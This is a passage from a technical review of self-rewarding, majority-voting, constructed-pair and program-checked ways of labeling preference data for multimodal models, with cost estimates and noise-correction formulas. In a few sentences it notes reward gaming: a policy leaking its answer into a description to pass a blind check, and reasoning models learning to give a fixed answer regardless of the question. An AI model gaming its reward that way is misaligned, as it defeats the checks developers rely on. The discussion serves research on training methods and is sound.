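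The instruction tuning also relied on outside help, in the form of human-labeled questions about videos and questions that ChatGPT wrote from human descriptions. The reward model also had 13 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the policy. With a 7B reward model, correctness fell from 3.63 to 3.47, so the larger model accounts for some of the improvement but not most of it.

### Testing a description without the image

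A model can sometimes answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. If a question asks for the color of a banana, "yellow" is a good guess. A reward for correct answers can't tell a guess from an observation, so Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, added a second reward for the description that comes before the answer. Their method doesn't use preference pairs. It works in two passes:

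1. The model receives the image and the question. It writes a description of everything relevant in the image, then its reasoning and an answer. A correct answer earns a reward.
2. The same model receives the question and its own description, but not the image, and answers again. If this answer is also correct, the description earns a separate reward.

For a question $q$ with the known answer $a^*$, the reward for a description $c$ is

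$$r_{\text{visual}}(q,c)=\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(c,q)=a^*\big]$$

where $f_\theta(c,q)$ is the model's answer in the second pass. The outside information is $a^*$. Li and colleagues took 47,000 questions with known answers from 24 existing datasets, so the model tests its own descriptions, but the datasets decide what counts as correct.

To isolate the effect of the second reward, the same models were also trained on the same questions with a reward for only the final answer. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests.

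| Model | Before training | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

The known answers produced most of the gain for the two Qwen models. The self-reward contributed more for MiMo-VL-7B, adding 3.5 of the 5.1 points gained.

There is less evidence that the second reward stopped models from guessing. Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash try to answer each question using only the trained model's description, then counted how often the trained model was right when that description was not sufficient. They report a rate of 9.8% for the 7B Qwen model with both rewards and 10.1% with the answer reward only, but a simple average of their seven test results gives 8.7% for both versions.

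A policy could also exploit the reward by working out the answer first and writing it into the description, which would then pass the test even if it described the rest of the image badly.

### Grading its own pictures

Some models can both interpret and generate images, and they are often better at recognizing a bad picture than at producing a good one. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to train image generators. The part of the model that interprets images scores each generated picture as a whole and also scores the individual objects in it. These scores determine which regions the generator learns to keep and which to change. The part that does the scoring is not updated during this training.

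On T2I-CompBench, a test of image generation from complex prompts, the method raised the Bagel model's score from 82.18 to 86.55. When Bagel reasoned before generating an image, the method raised its score from 84.46 to 88.37. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 82.18 to 88.37, which combines the effects of training and reasoning.

A separate segmentation model suggests where the objects are, but Bagel checks the locations and assigns all the scores. Jin and colleagues also mention that CLIP tends to treat a sentence as a bag of words. That would be a problem for Zhou and colleagues' method too, since CLIP may have trouble distinguishing a woman riding a motorcycle from a woman standing beside one.

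### The case against self-improvement in small models

Zhang and colleagues concluded in early 2025 that small multimodal models could not yet improve themselves across a broad range of tasks. They had LLaVA-OneVision-7B write eight answers to each prompt in their MM-RLHF dataset, ranked the answers with several reward models and trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. Better reward models helped slightly, but training on the human-labeled pairs gave far better results.

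The first of their two reasons is that a small model may never produce a correct answer to a hard question. If a model is right 30% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. If it is right 1% of the time, that falls to 8%. Real attempts aren't independent, and Zhang and colleagues found multiple-choice questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer all eight times.

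The second reason is that reward models fail outside the domain of their training data. Most of the available models had been trained on datasets such as LLaVA-RLHF and VLFeedback, which consist largely of conversations and everyday photographs, so they ranked answers about charts or mathematics poorly.

However, the experiment does not fairly compare human labels with self-labeling, because the human-labeled pairs contained answers from much stronger models, such as GPT-4o, while the other pairs contained only answers from the 7B policy. The human-labeled set's advantage could come from the labels, the stronger answers or both. To separate these effects, people would have to rank the policy's own eight answers. If all eight were wrong, they could write a correct one, as MM-RLHF's annotators did when every model failed.

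The labelers in the experiment were also separate reward models, so the second reason is little evidence of how well LLaVA-OneVision-7B would have judged its own answers. Xiong and colleagues had already improved the same model's conversation by using an untrained copy of it as the judge. Zhang and colleagues agree that sampling works better for conversation and long answers, because at least one of several attempts is usually reasonably good.

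### Repeated rounds

Much of the newer work replaces preference pairs with majority voting. The model answers a question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* and similar studies of text models explain why this can help and why the gains stop.

Suppose a model answers "7" in six of ten attempts and "9" in the other four. Training on the majority answer makes "7" more likely, which can raise accuracy on this question from 60% to 100% if 7 is correct, or lower it from 40% to zero if 9 is correct. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this sharpening, because the model concentrates on answers it already tended to give. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) likewise says that majority voting mainly makes multimodal models more consistent with themselves.

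Sharpening also makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the inconsistency that self-labelling depends on. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025), repeated selection from a text model's own outputs made alternative correct solutions harder to recover. The researchers countered this by also rewarding new lines of reasoning. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a more extreme case from earlier work, in which reasoning models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), the training process alone can cause performance to decline, even without a faulty reward.

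Multimodal models can collapse in a similar way. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling* (2026) reports that majority voting often leaves a model repeating one response instead of exploring other solutions. As a remedy, the paper proposes restarting the model's reasoning from points within its earlier answers, giving partial credit to less common answers and slightly altering the images.

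*EVE* (Heng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a less dramatic pattern when comparing two ways of training Qwen3-VL-8B without human labels. In VisPlay, the model writes questions about images and treats its own confident answers as correct. In the paper's own method, also called EVE, the model writes programs that edit images and has to work out which edit produced which picture. The true answer comes from running the program. Both methods used the same images and training settings. The table shows the average over eight tests.

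| Round | VisPlay | EVE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.48 | 66.48 |
| 1 | 67.63 | 67.46 |
| 2 | 67.45 | 68.21 |
| 3 | 67.69 | 68.43 |
| 4 | – | 68.69 |
| 5 | – | 68.68 |

After one round, the model's own labels were as useful as the verified answers. The labels then became less accurate, and VisPlay made almost no further progress. Its average was highest after the third round, so the model had stalled rather than collapsed, although Heng and colleagues call this degradation. EVE also stopped improving by the fifth round, which suggests that wrong labels are not the only limit.

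These results make Zhang and colleagues' conclusion look somewhat too pessimistic for newer small models, since the eight tests include mathematics and visual logic as well as conversation. But self-made labels improved scores by only about one point. *RISE* (2026), another majority-voting method, also produced smaller gains in later stages, and its results varied with the starting model.

The gains from Calibrated Self-Rewarding shrank over its three rounds too. Zhou and colleagues found that the CLIP scores of the chosen and rejected answers moved closer together as the model improved. They present this as a benefit because the pairs become more challenging. The smaller gap may also make more of the labels depend on noise.

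The evidence on whether larger models gain more is mixed. On the five tests that Heng and colleagues ran on both sizes of Qwen3-VL, three rounds of EVE raised the average score by 2.6 points for the 8B model and 1.3 for the 4B model. Heng and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had more trouble writing varied, working programs. With Calibrated Self-Rewarding, the smaller model gained 5.8 points and the larger one 3.9. None of these image-to-text experiments used a policy with more than 13 billion parameters, so they are a weak guide to what the largest current models could learn from their own judgments.

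Developers can limit drift by stopping early or by keeping the judge fixed. In *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026), the updated model proposes new questions about images each round, but the original model still rewrites and filters them. Keeping the judge fixed prevents it from becoming more lenient, but also from learning to detect new mistakes.

Another option is to add a small amount of outside information to every prompt. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, argue that purely self-generated signals are often unstable and prone to drift. They ask a stronger model for one answer $a$ to each prompt. The small model then scores its own candidates $y_k$ with that answer in view, and compares each score with the one it gives the stronger model's answer:

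$$r_k=g_\theta(x,a,y_k)-g_\theta(x,a,a)$$

Here $g_\theta$ is the small model's scoring function. Training shifts probability toward the candidates with the highest $r_k$. The stronger model writes one answer per prompt and never judges the candidates. In tests on writing, mathematics and image captioning, the method worked better than imitating the stronger model or using it as a judge, with the same number of requests or fewer. Kou and colleagues prove that their way of turning $r_k$ into training weights preserves the small model's ranking of its candidates, but not that the ranking is correct.

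## Preference pairs made without a judge

Self-labelling fails when a model confirms its own mistakes. Constructed pairs avoid this because the label does not depend on anyone's reading of the image. If a developer takes a correct description that mentions a motorcycle and changes "motorcycle" to "bicycle", the developer knows the changed version is worse without looking at the photograph. The developer still needs a good answer to start with and a way of damaging it that teaches the model something useful.

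### Repairing and damaging answers

The first multimodal versions used OpenAI's models to edit responses. In *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced HA-DPO, GPT-4 corrected a model's descriptions of 2,000 images using detailed human annotations. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced POVID, which treats 17,000 answers from LLaVA's instruction data as correct and has GPT-4V add false details, such as fishing poles in a boat. POVID also blurs images with noise during training so that the model makes its own mistakes and learns from them. HA-DPO raised the accuracy of an early model, MiniGPT-4, from 51% to 86% on one part of POPE, but before this training the model had answered "yes" to 99% of those questions. The share of false sentences in its descriptions fell only from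 47.3% to 44.4%. *Aligning Modalities* reports that POVID halved the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that named an absent object. However, when Yu and colleagues had people check answers on MHumanEval, they found hallucinations in 67.8% of POVID's answers and 53.4% of HA-DPO's, compared with 67.1% of LLaVA-1.5's.

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple trained the newer LLaVA 1.6-7B on POVID's pairs. Its POPE score rose from 86.4 to 88.1, and it mentioned more of the objects that were in the pictures. But MM-Vet fell from 43.9 to 40.6 and LLaVA-Bench from 80.9 to 78.6. The good answers probably explain part of this drop, since POVID takes them from instruction data that the model may already have learned to imitate. The researchers also planted errors in the answers that GPT-4V had rated highest in VLFeedback. Training on only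 5,000 of these pairs raised LLaVA-Bench to 88.6 and POPE to 87.5. Training on all of VLFeedback gave a slightly higher LLaVA-Bench score, 90.8, but lowered POPE to 81.8. The version with planted errors still depends on a judge, because GPT-4V picked the good answers.

The policy can also produce the corrupted answer itself. In BDHS, Amirloo and colleagues cut each sentence of a good answer at a random point and had the policy finish it with about 99% of the image features hidden, so the ending comes mostly from patterns the policy learned in training. Training on 5,000 such pairs raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 86.3 and the POPE score to 88.8. On a version of MMHal-Bench whose judge is given the image, however, the score fell from 2.75 to 2.71.

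### A judge that learns from planted errors

Constructed pairs can train a judge as well as a policy. At Meta, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, started with Llama-3.2-11B, an open model that did worse than guessing on VL-RewardBench. They took 100,000 prompts about images from LLaVA-OneVision's training data and ran four rounds of the following steps:

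1. For open-ended questions, the original model writes answers and then rewrites some of them with false details, keeping the style and length. In one example, a downtown area with glass skyscrapers becomes a quiet suburb with brick buildings.
2. For closed questions, which have a number, an option or a short phrase as the answer, the model answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the chosen one if at least five attempts agree. A random different answer becomes the rejected one.
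3. The current judge compares the two answers several times and writes out its reasoning. The researchers keep the reasoning only if it reaches the expected label, and only for pairs that the judge gets right with the answers in either order.
4. They fine-tune the judge on the reasoning they kept.

Only pairs made by planting errors in an answer have a label that is known in advance. The original open-ended answer may already contain mistakes, but the version with added errors should still be worse. A majority answer can be wrong, as in any form of self-labelling.

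As the judge improved, the share of its reasoning that passed the filter rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round. The table shows its accuracy on the two benchmarks for judges.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, average | 38.3% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% | 62.4% |
| Its hallucination category | 30.4% | 36.2% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
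| Multimodal RewardBench, average | 49.9% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 53.9% | 71.3% |
| Its questions about images | 56.5% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 87.2% |
| Its safety category | 31.7% | 28.9% | 30.4% | 30.7% | 32.9% | 66.8% |

The gains are large for a method without human preference labels, but the starting scores were very low, and both final averages are only about four points above guessing. Safety hardly improved, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful content in the pairs. They also used the two benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so labeled data played a small part.

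Surprisingly, on the categories with closed questions, majority answers produced a better judge than the correct answers supplied with the datasets, by about 9% on average. One reason is that more of the majority pairs survived the filter. When the researchers used equal numbers of pairs, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. They suspect that a judge can prefer the correct answer for a bad reason, as in one example where the reasoning is mostly about style and misses a transcription error. That could happen with majority answers too, so the rest of the gap remains unexplained.

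### One changed fact in a caption

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trains far fewer weights. It leaves Qwen3-VL unchanged and trains only a linear scorer, a list of weights that turns the model's internal state into a single number. For the smallest version of the model, which has 2 billion parameters, the scorer has 2,048 weights. The good answers come from a set of 70,000 captions in PixMo, a public collection. A simple program makes most of the bad ones by replacing words for colors, numbers, sizes or positions. If a caption mentions two brown horses next to a red fence, for example, the program makes the fence blue. The two captions have the same length and style, so the scorer can tell them apart only by the color of the fence.

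For an image $I$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the score is

$$s_w(I,x,y)=w^\top\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}h_t^{(N-k)}$$

where $h_t^{(N-k)}$ is the vector for token $t$ in the layer that lies $k$ below the top of a network with $N$ layers, and $w$ holds the weights. The score is thus a weighted sum of the average token vector. Training uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model, and compares every good caption in a batch of eight with every bad one.

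The paper gives a simplified argument for changing a single fact. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the captions is right about some detail, and each edit turns a right version into a wrong one or a wrong version into a right one. The loss is then lowest when the right version scores higher by

$$\Delta^*=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 90% of the captions are right, the gap is 2.2, so the scorer learns the correct order even though a tenth of its labels are wrong. Under the same assumptions, using captions of other images as the bad answers produces no gap at all, because they teach only which topics fit the picture. An experiment pointed the same way. A model trained only on captions of other images got 99% of its training pairs right, yet did slightly worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained model. (The final recipe still includes a few of these pairs, along with captions whose sentences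 the program has shuffled or whose endings it has swapped.)

Using a model to write the bad answers worked much worse. When the researchers paired PixMo's captions with Qwen3-VL's captions for the same images, the scorer got only 36% of Multimodal RewardBench right. It had learned to recognize who wrote a caption, much like the policy in the VLFeedback study that always preferred GPT-4V's answers.

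The choice of layer mattered more than any training setting. The best layer was four below the top in the 2B model and twelve below in the 8B and 32B models. In the 4B model, reading the best layer instead of the last added 5.8 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench.

With the 32B model, the scorer beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. The table breaks this down by category, using the GPT-4o results from Lin and colleagues.

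| Category of VL-RewardBench | Pairs | 32B scorer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 181 | 47.5% | 49.1% |
| Hallucination | 749 | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| Reasoning | 317 | 66.3% | 70.5% |
| All pairs | 1,247 | 72.4% | 65.8% |

The whole lead comes from the hallucination category, and hallucinations are what the edited captions train the scorer to detect. If the three categories counted equally, the lead would shrink to 2.5 points. On Multimodal RewardBench, the scorer and GPT-4o were about level. The scorer also seems to use only part of what the 32B model has learned. On a third benchmark, which includes generated images, the 32B model was right 64.6% of the time when asked to write a judgment, compared with 59.9% for the scorer.

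The researchers also trained scorers on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V and on the same number of edited captions. The scorers trained on captions did 3 to 5 points better, but the captions were 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V answers, so those scorers were trained on more text. When the researchers trained the whole 2B model on the RLAIF-V pairs instead of only a scorer, it reached 61.3% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 58.4% for the caption-trained scorer.

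"Unsupervised" also needs some qualification. The captions are existing text, which the paper sometimes calls web captions and sometimes human captions. The researchers chose the layer based on its results on Multimodal RewardBench, so they count only the other two benchmarks as independent tests. The scorer inherits whatever Qwen3-VL learned from its training data, including any human feedback.

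### Planted errors and real ones

A model describing a horse may invent a fence, because horses often stand near one, and then describe the fence's color and position. It is more likely to do this than to call a red fence blue, a mistake it rarely makes when it sees the fence. Changing one word in a description cannot reproduce such linked errors, but *ZINA* (2025), a study of detecting and correcting hallucinations, plants errors that depend on one another in this way. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, warns that success on planted errors does not necessarily carry over to real ones.

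*DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models detect planted and real errors. Annotators corrected the real errors in 1,000 long captions by Gemini 3 Pro, and another model then planted new errors in the corrected captions. The models under test had to mark the wrong words, and were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses errors and when it marks correct words. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.45 and 0.07. The researchers had removed planted errors that GPT-5.2 could spot without the image, so those that remained were not especially easy. Some of the gap may arise because real errors are sparse in certain kinds of image, since only 26% of the nature captions had any. The models ranked similarly on both kinds of error, so planted errors are a reasonable way to compare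 judges, although they overestimate how well every judge detects real errors.

Making planted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports a text-only experiment that trained small models to notice and fix planted mistakes in multiplication. For Gemma 3, the program that planted the mistakes could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of real ones. Yet the trained model noticed 83% of planted mistakes and only 20% of those made by a version of itself without this training. Wu and colleagues think context explains the gap, since a model makes a particular mistake at a particular point for a reason, while the program plants mistakes at random.

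The caption scorers had the same weakness. In a test with real captions and edited copies, they scored the original higher at least 93% of the time. But when they picked the best of 16 captions Qwen3-VL wrote for the same image, their picks contained hallucinations about as often as an ordinary answer.

### Retraining on the policy's own answers

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* built its preference pairs using the policy's own errors. Qwen3-VL wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a program sorted them into right and wrong. For captions, the program looked for mentioned objects that were missing from COCO's human-made object labels. For mathematics and exam questions, it compared the final answer with the known one. Pairing right answers with wrong ones gave 3,462 pairs, about 70% of them from the mathematics and exam questions. The scorer changed only in its training data.

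The table shows how often the chosen caption named an absent object, averaged over two sizes of the policy and two sets of prompts.

| How the caption was chosen | Captions naming an absent object |
|---|---|
| One ordinary answer, no choice | 37.1% |
| Best of 16, scorer trained on edited captions (8B) | 39.7% |
| Best of 16, scorer retrained on checked answers (2B) | 32.1% |
| Best of 16, perfect choice | 7.7% |

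The retrained scorer cut caption hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR's per-caption rate, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. The benchmark contrasts answers by other models, while the new pairs contrast one policy's successes and failures, so a scorer can improve at one task and get worse at the other. Elsewhere in the paper, two scorers with almost the same benchmark score also behaved differently in use. The drop in accuracy may be avoidable, however. In the 4B model, a scorer already trained on edited captions rose from 68.0% to 69.0% after further training on the new pairs.

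CHAIR provided both the caption labels and the test, so the result shows that the captions mention fewer objects from COCO's list that aren't in the image, not that they are more accurate in general. The result is also still far from what a perfect choice would achieve.

The checks have helped to choose among finished answers, but so far there is little sign that they improve training. After one round of DPO on the checked pairs, the share of the 2B policy's captions that named an absent object fell from 44.6% to 41.4%. Training on pairs with the better answer picked at random lowered it to 41.2%. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) also builds pairs from the policy's own answers, over repeated rounds, but uses a trained classifier to estimate which answers contain hallucinations.

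### Answers a program can check

Multiple-choice questions, counting and many mathematics problems have a known answer, so a program can grade the policy directly. Developers can use the result as a reward in reinforcement learning, as Vision-SR1 does, or sort several attempts into pairs. A pair needs at least one right and one wrong attempt. If the policy is right with probability $p$ and its $n$ attempts are independent, the chance of getting both is

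$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

If the policy attempts a question 16 times, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer to pair is almost 100% when it is right half the time, but only 15% when it is right 1% or 99% of the time. Very hard and very easy questions therefore produce few pairs.

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to exploit, since a blind guess among four options earns the reward a quarter of the time. An exact count or a calculated length is harder to guess. The known answers can also be wrong. Amirloo and colleagues reviewed 100 answers marked as errors on POPE, and in up to 20 of those cases the known answer was wrong or debatable.

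Programs can check parts of more open-ended tasks. For image generation, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses an object detector to test whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, color and position. A scorer trained on those results picked images that passed the test 5.4 points more often than random choice did. For captions, checking against a list of objects catches an invented chair if chairs are on the list, but it misses a wrong color or an invented action. It also doesn't detect omissions, and neither does RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims.

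No such check can determine whether a description includes what a blind pedestrian needs to know, whether an explanation suits a child, or whether the model should have refused a request. In these cases, a person or a model still has to compare the answers.

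## What a label costs and how far each source scales

Published prices for preference labels range from almost nothing to more than a dollar, but they cover different work. The price of a human ranking usually leaves out the cost of writing the two answers, while the GPU time reported for an open-weight labeler may include it. Some labels also settle one comparison and others settle six. A simple budget makes the sources easier to compare:

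$$C = F + N\,(a + \ell + qk)$$

$F$ is the one-off cost of setting up, such as writing guidelines. $N$ is the number of items, where an item is one image and prompt with all its answers. For each item, $a$ is the cost of producing the answers and $\ell$ the cost of labeling them. Someone checks a share $q$ of the items, at a cost of $k$ each. If the total cost is $C$ and each item yields $m$ usable pairs, the cost per pair is $C/(Nm)$.

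No study reports every term. The table separates the published figures from what follows from them by arithmetic.

| Dataset and labeler | Reported | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF, people | 3,000 dollars for 10,000 comparisons | 30 cents per comparison |
| MM-RLHF, people | Over 8 minutes per long question | About 1,280 hours for 9,575 long questions |
| VLFeedback, GPT-4V | 0.4 cents per instruction | About 330 dollars for the dataset |
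| RLAIF-V 7B, open 34B model | 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs for 16,000 instructions | 0.024 GPU-hours per instruction |
| RLAIF-V 12B, the policy itself | 50 hours on the same hardware | 0.025 GPU-hours per instruction |
| Edited captions, no labeler | 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core | 2,200 pairs per second |

### People

The MM-RLHF paper reports labeling times but not wages. Yu and colleagues paid an average of 10 dollars an hour for a different job, correcting and extending the long image descriptions in their RefoMB test. At that rate, the long questions in MM-RLHF would cost about 12,800 dollars to label, or 1.33 dollars each. Each question yields up to six pairs, so a pair would cost as little as 22 cents. That is less than in LLaVA-RLHF, even though MM-RLHF's annotators also wrote scores and reasons. But six pairs from one image are less useful than six separate comparisons.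 When an annotator ranks four answers from best to worst, three of the pairs follow from the other three, and one misreading of the image can make several pairs wrong.

The long questions make up only a third of the dataset. If every question had taken 8 minutes, the total would be 4,000 hours, or $40,000 at $10 an hour. Judging by the staffing, the real figure could be higher. If all the annotators had worked full time for the two months, they would have put in about 17,000 hours, which would cost $170,000 before paying the experts who supervised them. Some annotators may have worked part time, but relabeling poor work must also have taken many hours that aren't included in the 8-minute figure.

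Checking can take more effort than writing the first draft, so a budget based on the draft alone can miss most of the work. For RefoMB, GPT-4V and GPT-4 drafted a description of each of 120 images, and annotators corrected it. At least two graduate students then verified each description, and every one went through three or more rounds of changes.

### Proprietary models

Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4V's labels at 0.03 cents per criterion per answer. With three criteria and four answers, that comes to 0.36 cents per instruction, which they round to 0.4. Each instruction yielded 4.85 pairs on average, so each pair cost less than a tenth of a cent.

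The paper's comparison with human labels is inconsistent. A table lists LLaVA-RLHF at 50 cents per sample, which would make the cost of GPT-4V 1/125 of the human cost. According to the text, GPT-4V cost about 1/45 as much as human annotation, which implies a human price of about 18 cents. Neither price matches the 30 cents implied by figures from Sun and colleagues, who are the best source because they paid for the labels.

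The 0.4-cent figure also looks too low. When OpenAI released the preview version of GPT-4V in late 2023, it charged 1 cent per 1,000 input tokens and 3 cents per 1,000 output tokens. At those prices, 0.4 cents would buy 400 input tokens and no reply. Each request contained an image, four answers and instructions for rating them on three criteria, and each reply contained 12 ratings with reasons. A fairly conservative guess is 800 input tokens and 300 output tokens, which would cost 1.7 cents. The whole dataset would then have cost about 1,400 dollars instead of 330.

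Even at the higher price, a pair costs about a third of a cent, or roughly 1/85 as much as a LLaVA-RLHF comparison. Other parts of the project may have cost as much as the labels. Training Silkie took up to 20 hours on 16 A100s, or 320 GPU-hours, which would cost 640 dollars at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. The labeling price excludes the cost of running the 12 models that wrote the answers.

### Open-weight models and self-labelling

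The RLAIF-V figure of 0.024 GPU-hours per instruction is about 86 seconds on one GPU. It covers all of data collection, including writing the answers, splitting them into claims and checking each claim. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, an instruction costs 4.8 cents and the full set of 16,000 costs 768 dollars. Each extra dollar in the hourly rate adds 2.4 cents per instruction.

The setup took little compute by comparison. Yu and colleagues spent 1.2 hours on eight A100s collecting examples for the model that splits answers into claims, and another half hour training it. The total was under 14 GPU-hours, and a developer can reuse the model for later policies. Collecting the preference data took eight times as long as the 6 hours needed to train the 7B policy on it.

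Self-labeling removed the need for a stronger model in this case, but it saved no time. The 12B policy took 50 hours to collect data with itself as the labeler, while the 7B policy took 48 hours with a 34B labeler. A 12B labeler should be faster than a 34B one, but a 12B policy takes longer than a 7B one to write the answers, and the two effects may have roughly canceled out.

### Constructed pairs

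Edited captions cost almost nothing because a program only has to replace a few words. The 10 seconds do not include the time spent collecting the original captions, which came from another project. A developer without a suitable set of captions would have to pay for one, and that cost belongs in $a$.

Constructed pairs are more expensive when the answers are images. To train a judge of generated images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* changed a detail in a prompt and generated an image from each version. Each image took about 7 seconds of GPU time, so the 1,212 pairs took about 5 GPU-hours, or 0.004 GPU-hours per pair. At 2 dollars per GPU-hour, each pair cost a little under a cent.

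### One job at the same rates

The table below estimates the cost of labeling 100,000 items, assuming $10 per annotator-hour, $2 per GPU-hour, and proprietary-model prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. These are round figures for comparison, not quotes from late 2026. The second column gives the amount of work, so readers can recalculate the costs with current prices.

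| Source | Work | Cost in dollars | Pairs | Cents per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, ranking two answers | 3,000 hours | 30,000 | 100,000 | 30 |
| People, scoring and ranking four answers with reasons | 13,300 hours | 133,000 | Up to 600,000 | 22 |
| Proprietary model, brief reasons | 80 million input and 30 million output tokens | 460 | 485,000 | 0.1 |
| Proprietary model, reasoning at length first | 80 million input and 230 million output tokens | 2,460 | 485,000 | 0.5 |
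| Open 34B model, checking claims | 2,400 GPU-hours | 4,800 | Up to 200,000 | 2.4 |
| 12B policy labeling itself, checking claims | 2,500 GPU-hours | 5,000 | Up to 200,000 | 2.5 |
| Edited captions | 45 seconds on one core | Under 1 | 100,000 | Almost 0 |

Only the two rows on claim checking include the cost of writing the answers. The row on reasoning at length assumes 2,000 extra output tokens per request.

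Human labels cost far more than any other kind, and no plausible change in the assumed rates would alter that. The cost ranking of the other sources is much less certain. In these estimates, checking claims with an open model costs about ten times as much as having a proprietary model grade whole answers, but the GPU times come from a 2024 experiment that queried a 34B model separately about every claim. A newer open model that compared whole answers in one pass would probably need much less time. The cost per pair is also somewhat inflated because Yu and colleagues kept at most two pairs per instruction to save training time, and found that discarding the rest did little harm.

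When labels are cheap, checking them can become the largest expense. If people spend two minutes on each of 2,000 items, or 2% of the job, their work costs about 670 dollars, more than the 460 dollars for the proprietary model's labels. A smaller check costs less but gives a less precise estimate. For example, Li and colleagues found 76% agreement between GPT-4V and people on a sample of 200 pairs. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 6 percentage points either way, and halving it would take 800 pairs.

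### Paying for wrong labels

Cheap labels are poor value if they are often wrong. When the errors are random, a developer can compensate by collecting more labels, and can easily calculate how many are needed.

Count a correct label as +1 and a wrong one as −1. If a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, the average is

$$(1-e)\cdot 1 + e\cdot(-1) = 1-2e$$

Wrong labels cancel out some of the correct ones, so the signal shrinks from 1 to $1-2e$. The random scatter in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To get the same ratio of signal to scatter as $n_0$ clean labels would give, a developer therefore needs

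$$n = \frac{n_0}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Share of labels that are wrong | Signal left | Labels needed for each clean one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 33% | 0.34 | 8.7 |

At 50%, the labels are coin flips and no number of them is enough.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for wrong labels. Their proof assumes that the errors are random and that the developer knows how common they are. It also assumes a simplified type of policy, and a starting model whose answers are varied enough to learn from. The corrected loss is

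$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w \succ y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l \succ y_w)}{1-2e}$$

where $\mathcal{L}(y_w \succ y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_l \succ y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed. On average, the subtraction removes the effect of the wrong labels, so the corrected loss equals the loss on clean data.

Ordinary DPO has no such correction, and more data does not fully make up for it. According to *ROPO* (2024), if the true probability of preferring an answer is $P$ and a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, the policy that best fits the noisy labels prefers that answer with probability $P + (1-2P)e$. With 10% of labels flipped, a preference of 90% becomes 82%. The policy still ranks the two answers correctly, but extra pairs only bring its preference closer to 82%.

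Chowdhury and colleagues tested their correction on a text model that completes movie reviews and gets a higher reward for positive ones. They reversed 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO had an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 for both the corrected version and DPO on clean labels. The formula suggests that a 40% error rate would require 25 times as many labels, but the corrected version matched DPO on clean labels without any extra. The task was probably so easy that 10,000 pairs were far more than enough, so the formula may still be a rough guide for harder tasks.

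If all errors were random, cheap labels would nearly always be the better buy. Suppose people charge 30 cents per comparison and are wrong 5% of the time, so that it takes 37 cents of their labels to match one error-free label. A proprietary model at 0.46 cents per request would still be cheaper by this measure if it were wrong 44% of the time, even if each request labeled only one pair. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the developer also has to produce answers for the extra pairs and train on them.

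The correction does not work for systematic errors, such as a labeler's regular preference for longer answers. Collecting more of these labels only reinforces the preference. In a text experiment, *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to answer length. When 20% or more were reversed, a training method designed to handle noisy labels did worse than ordinary DPO. A developer using the formula should first check whether the errors have a pattern.

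### Time, expertise and privacy

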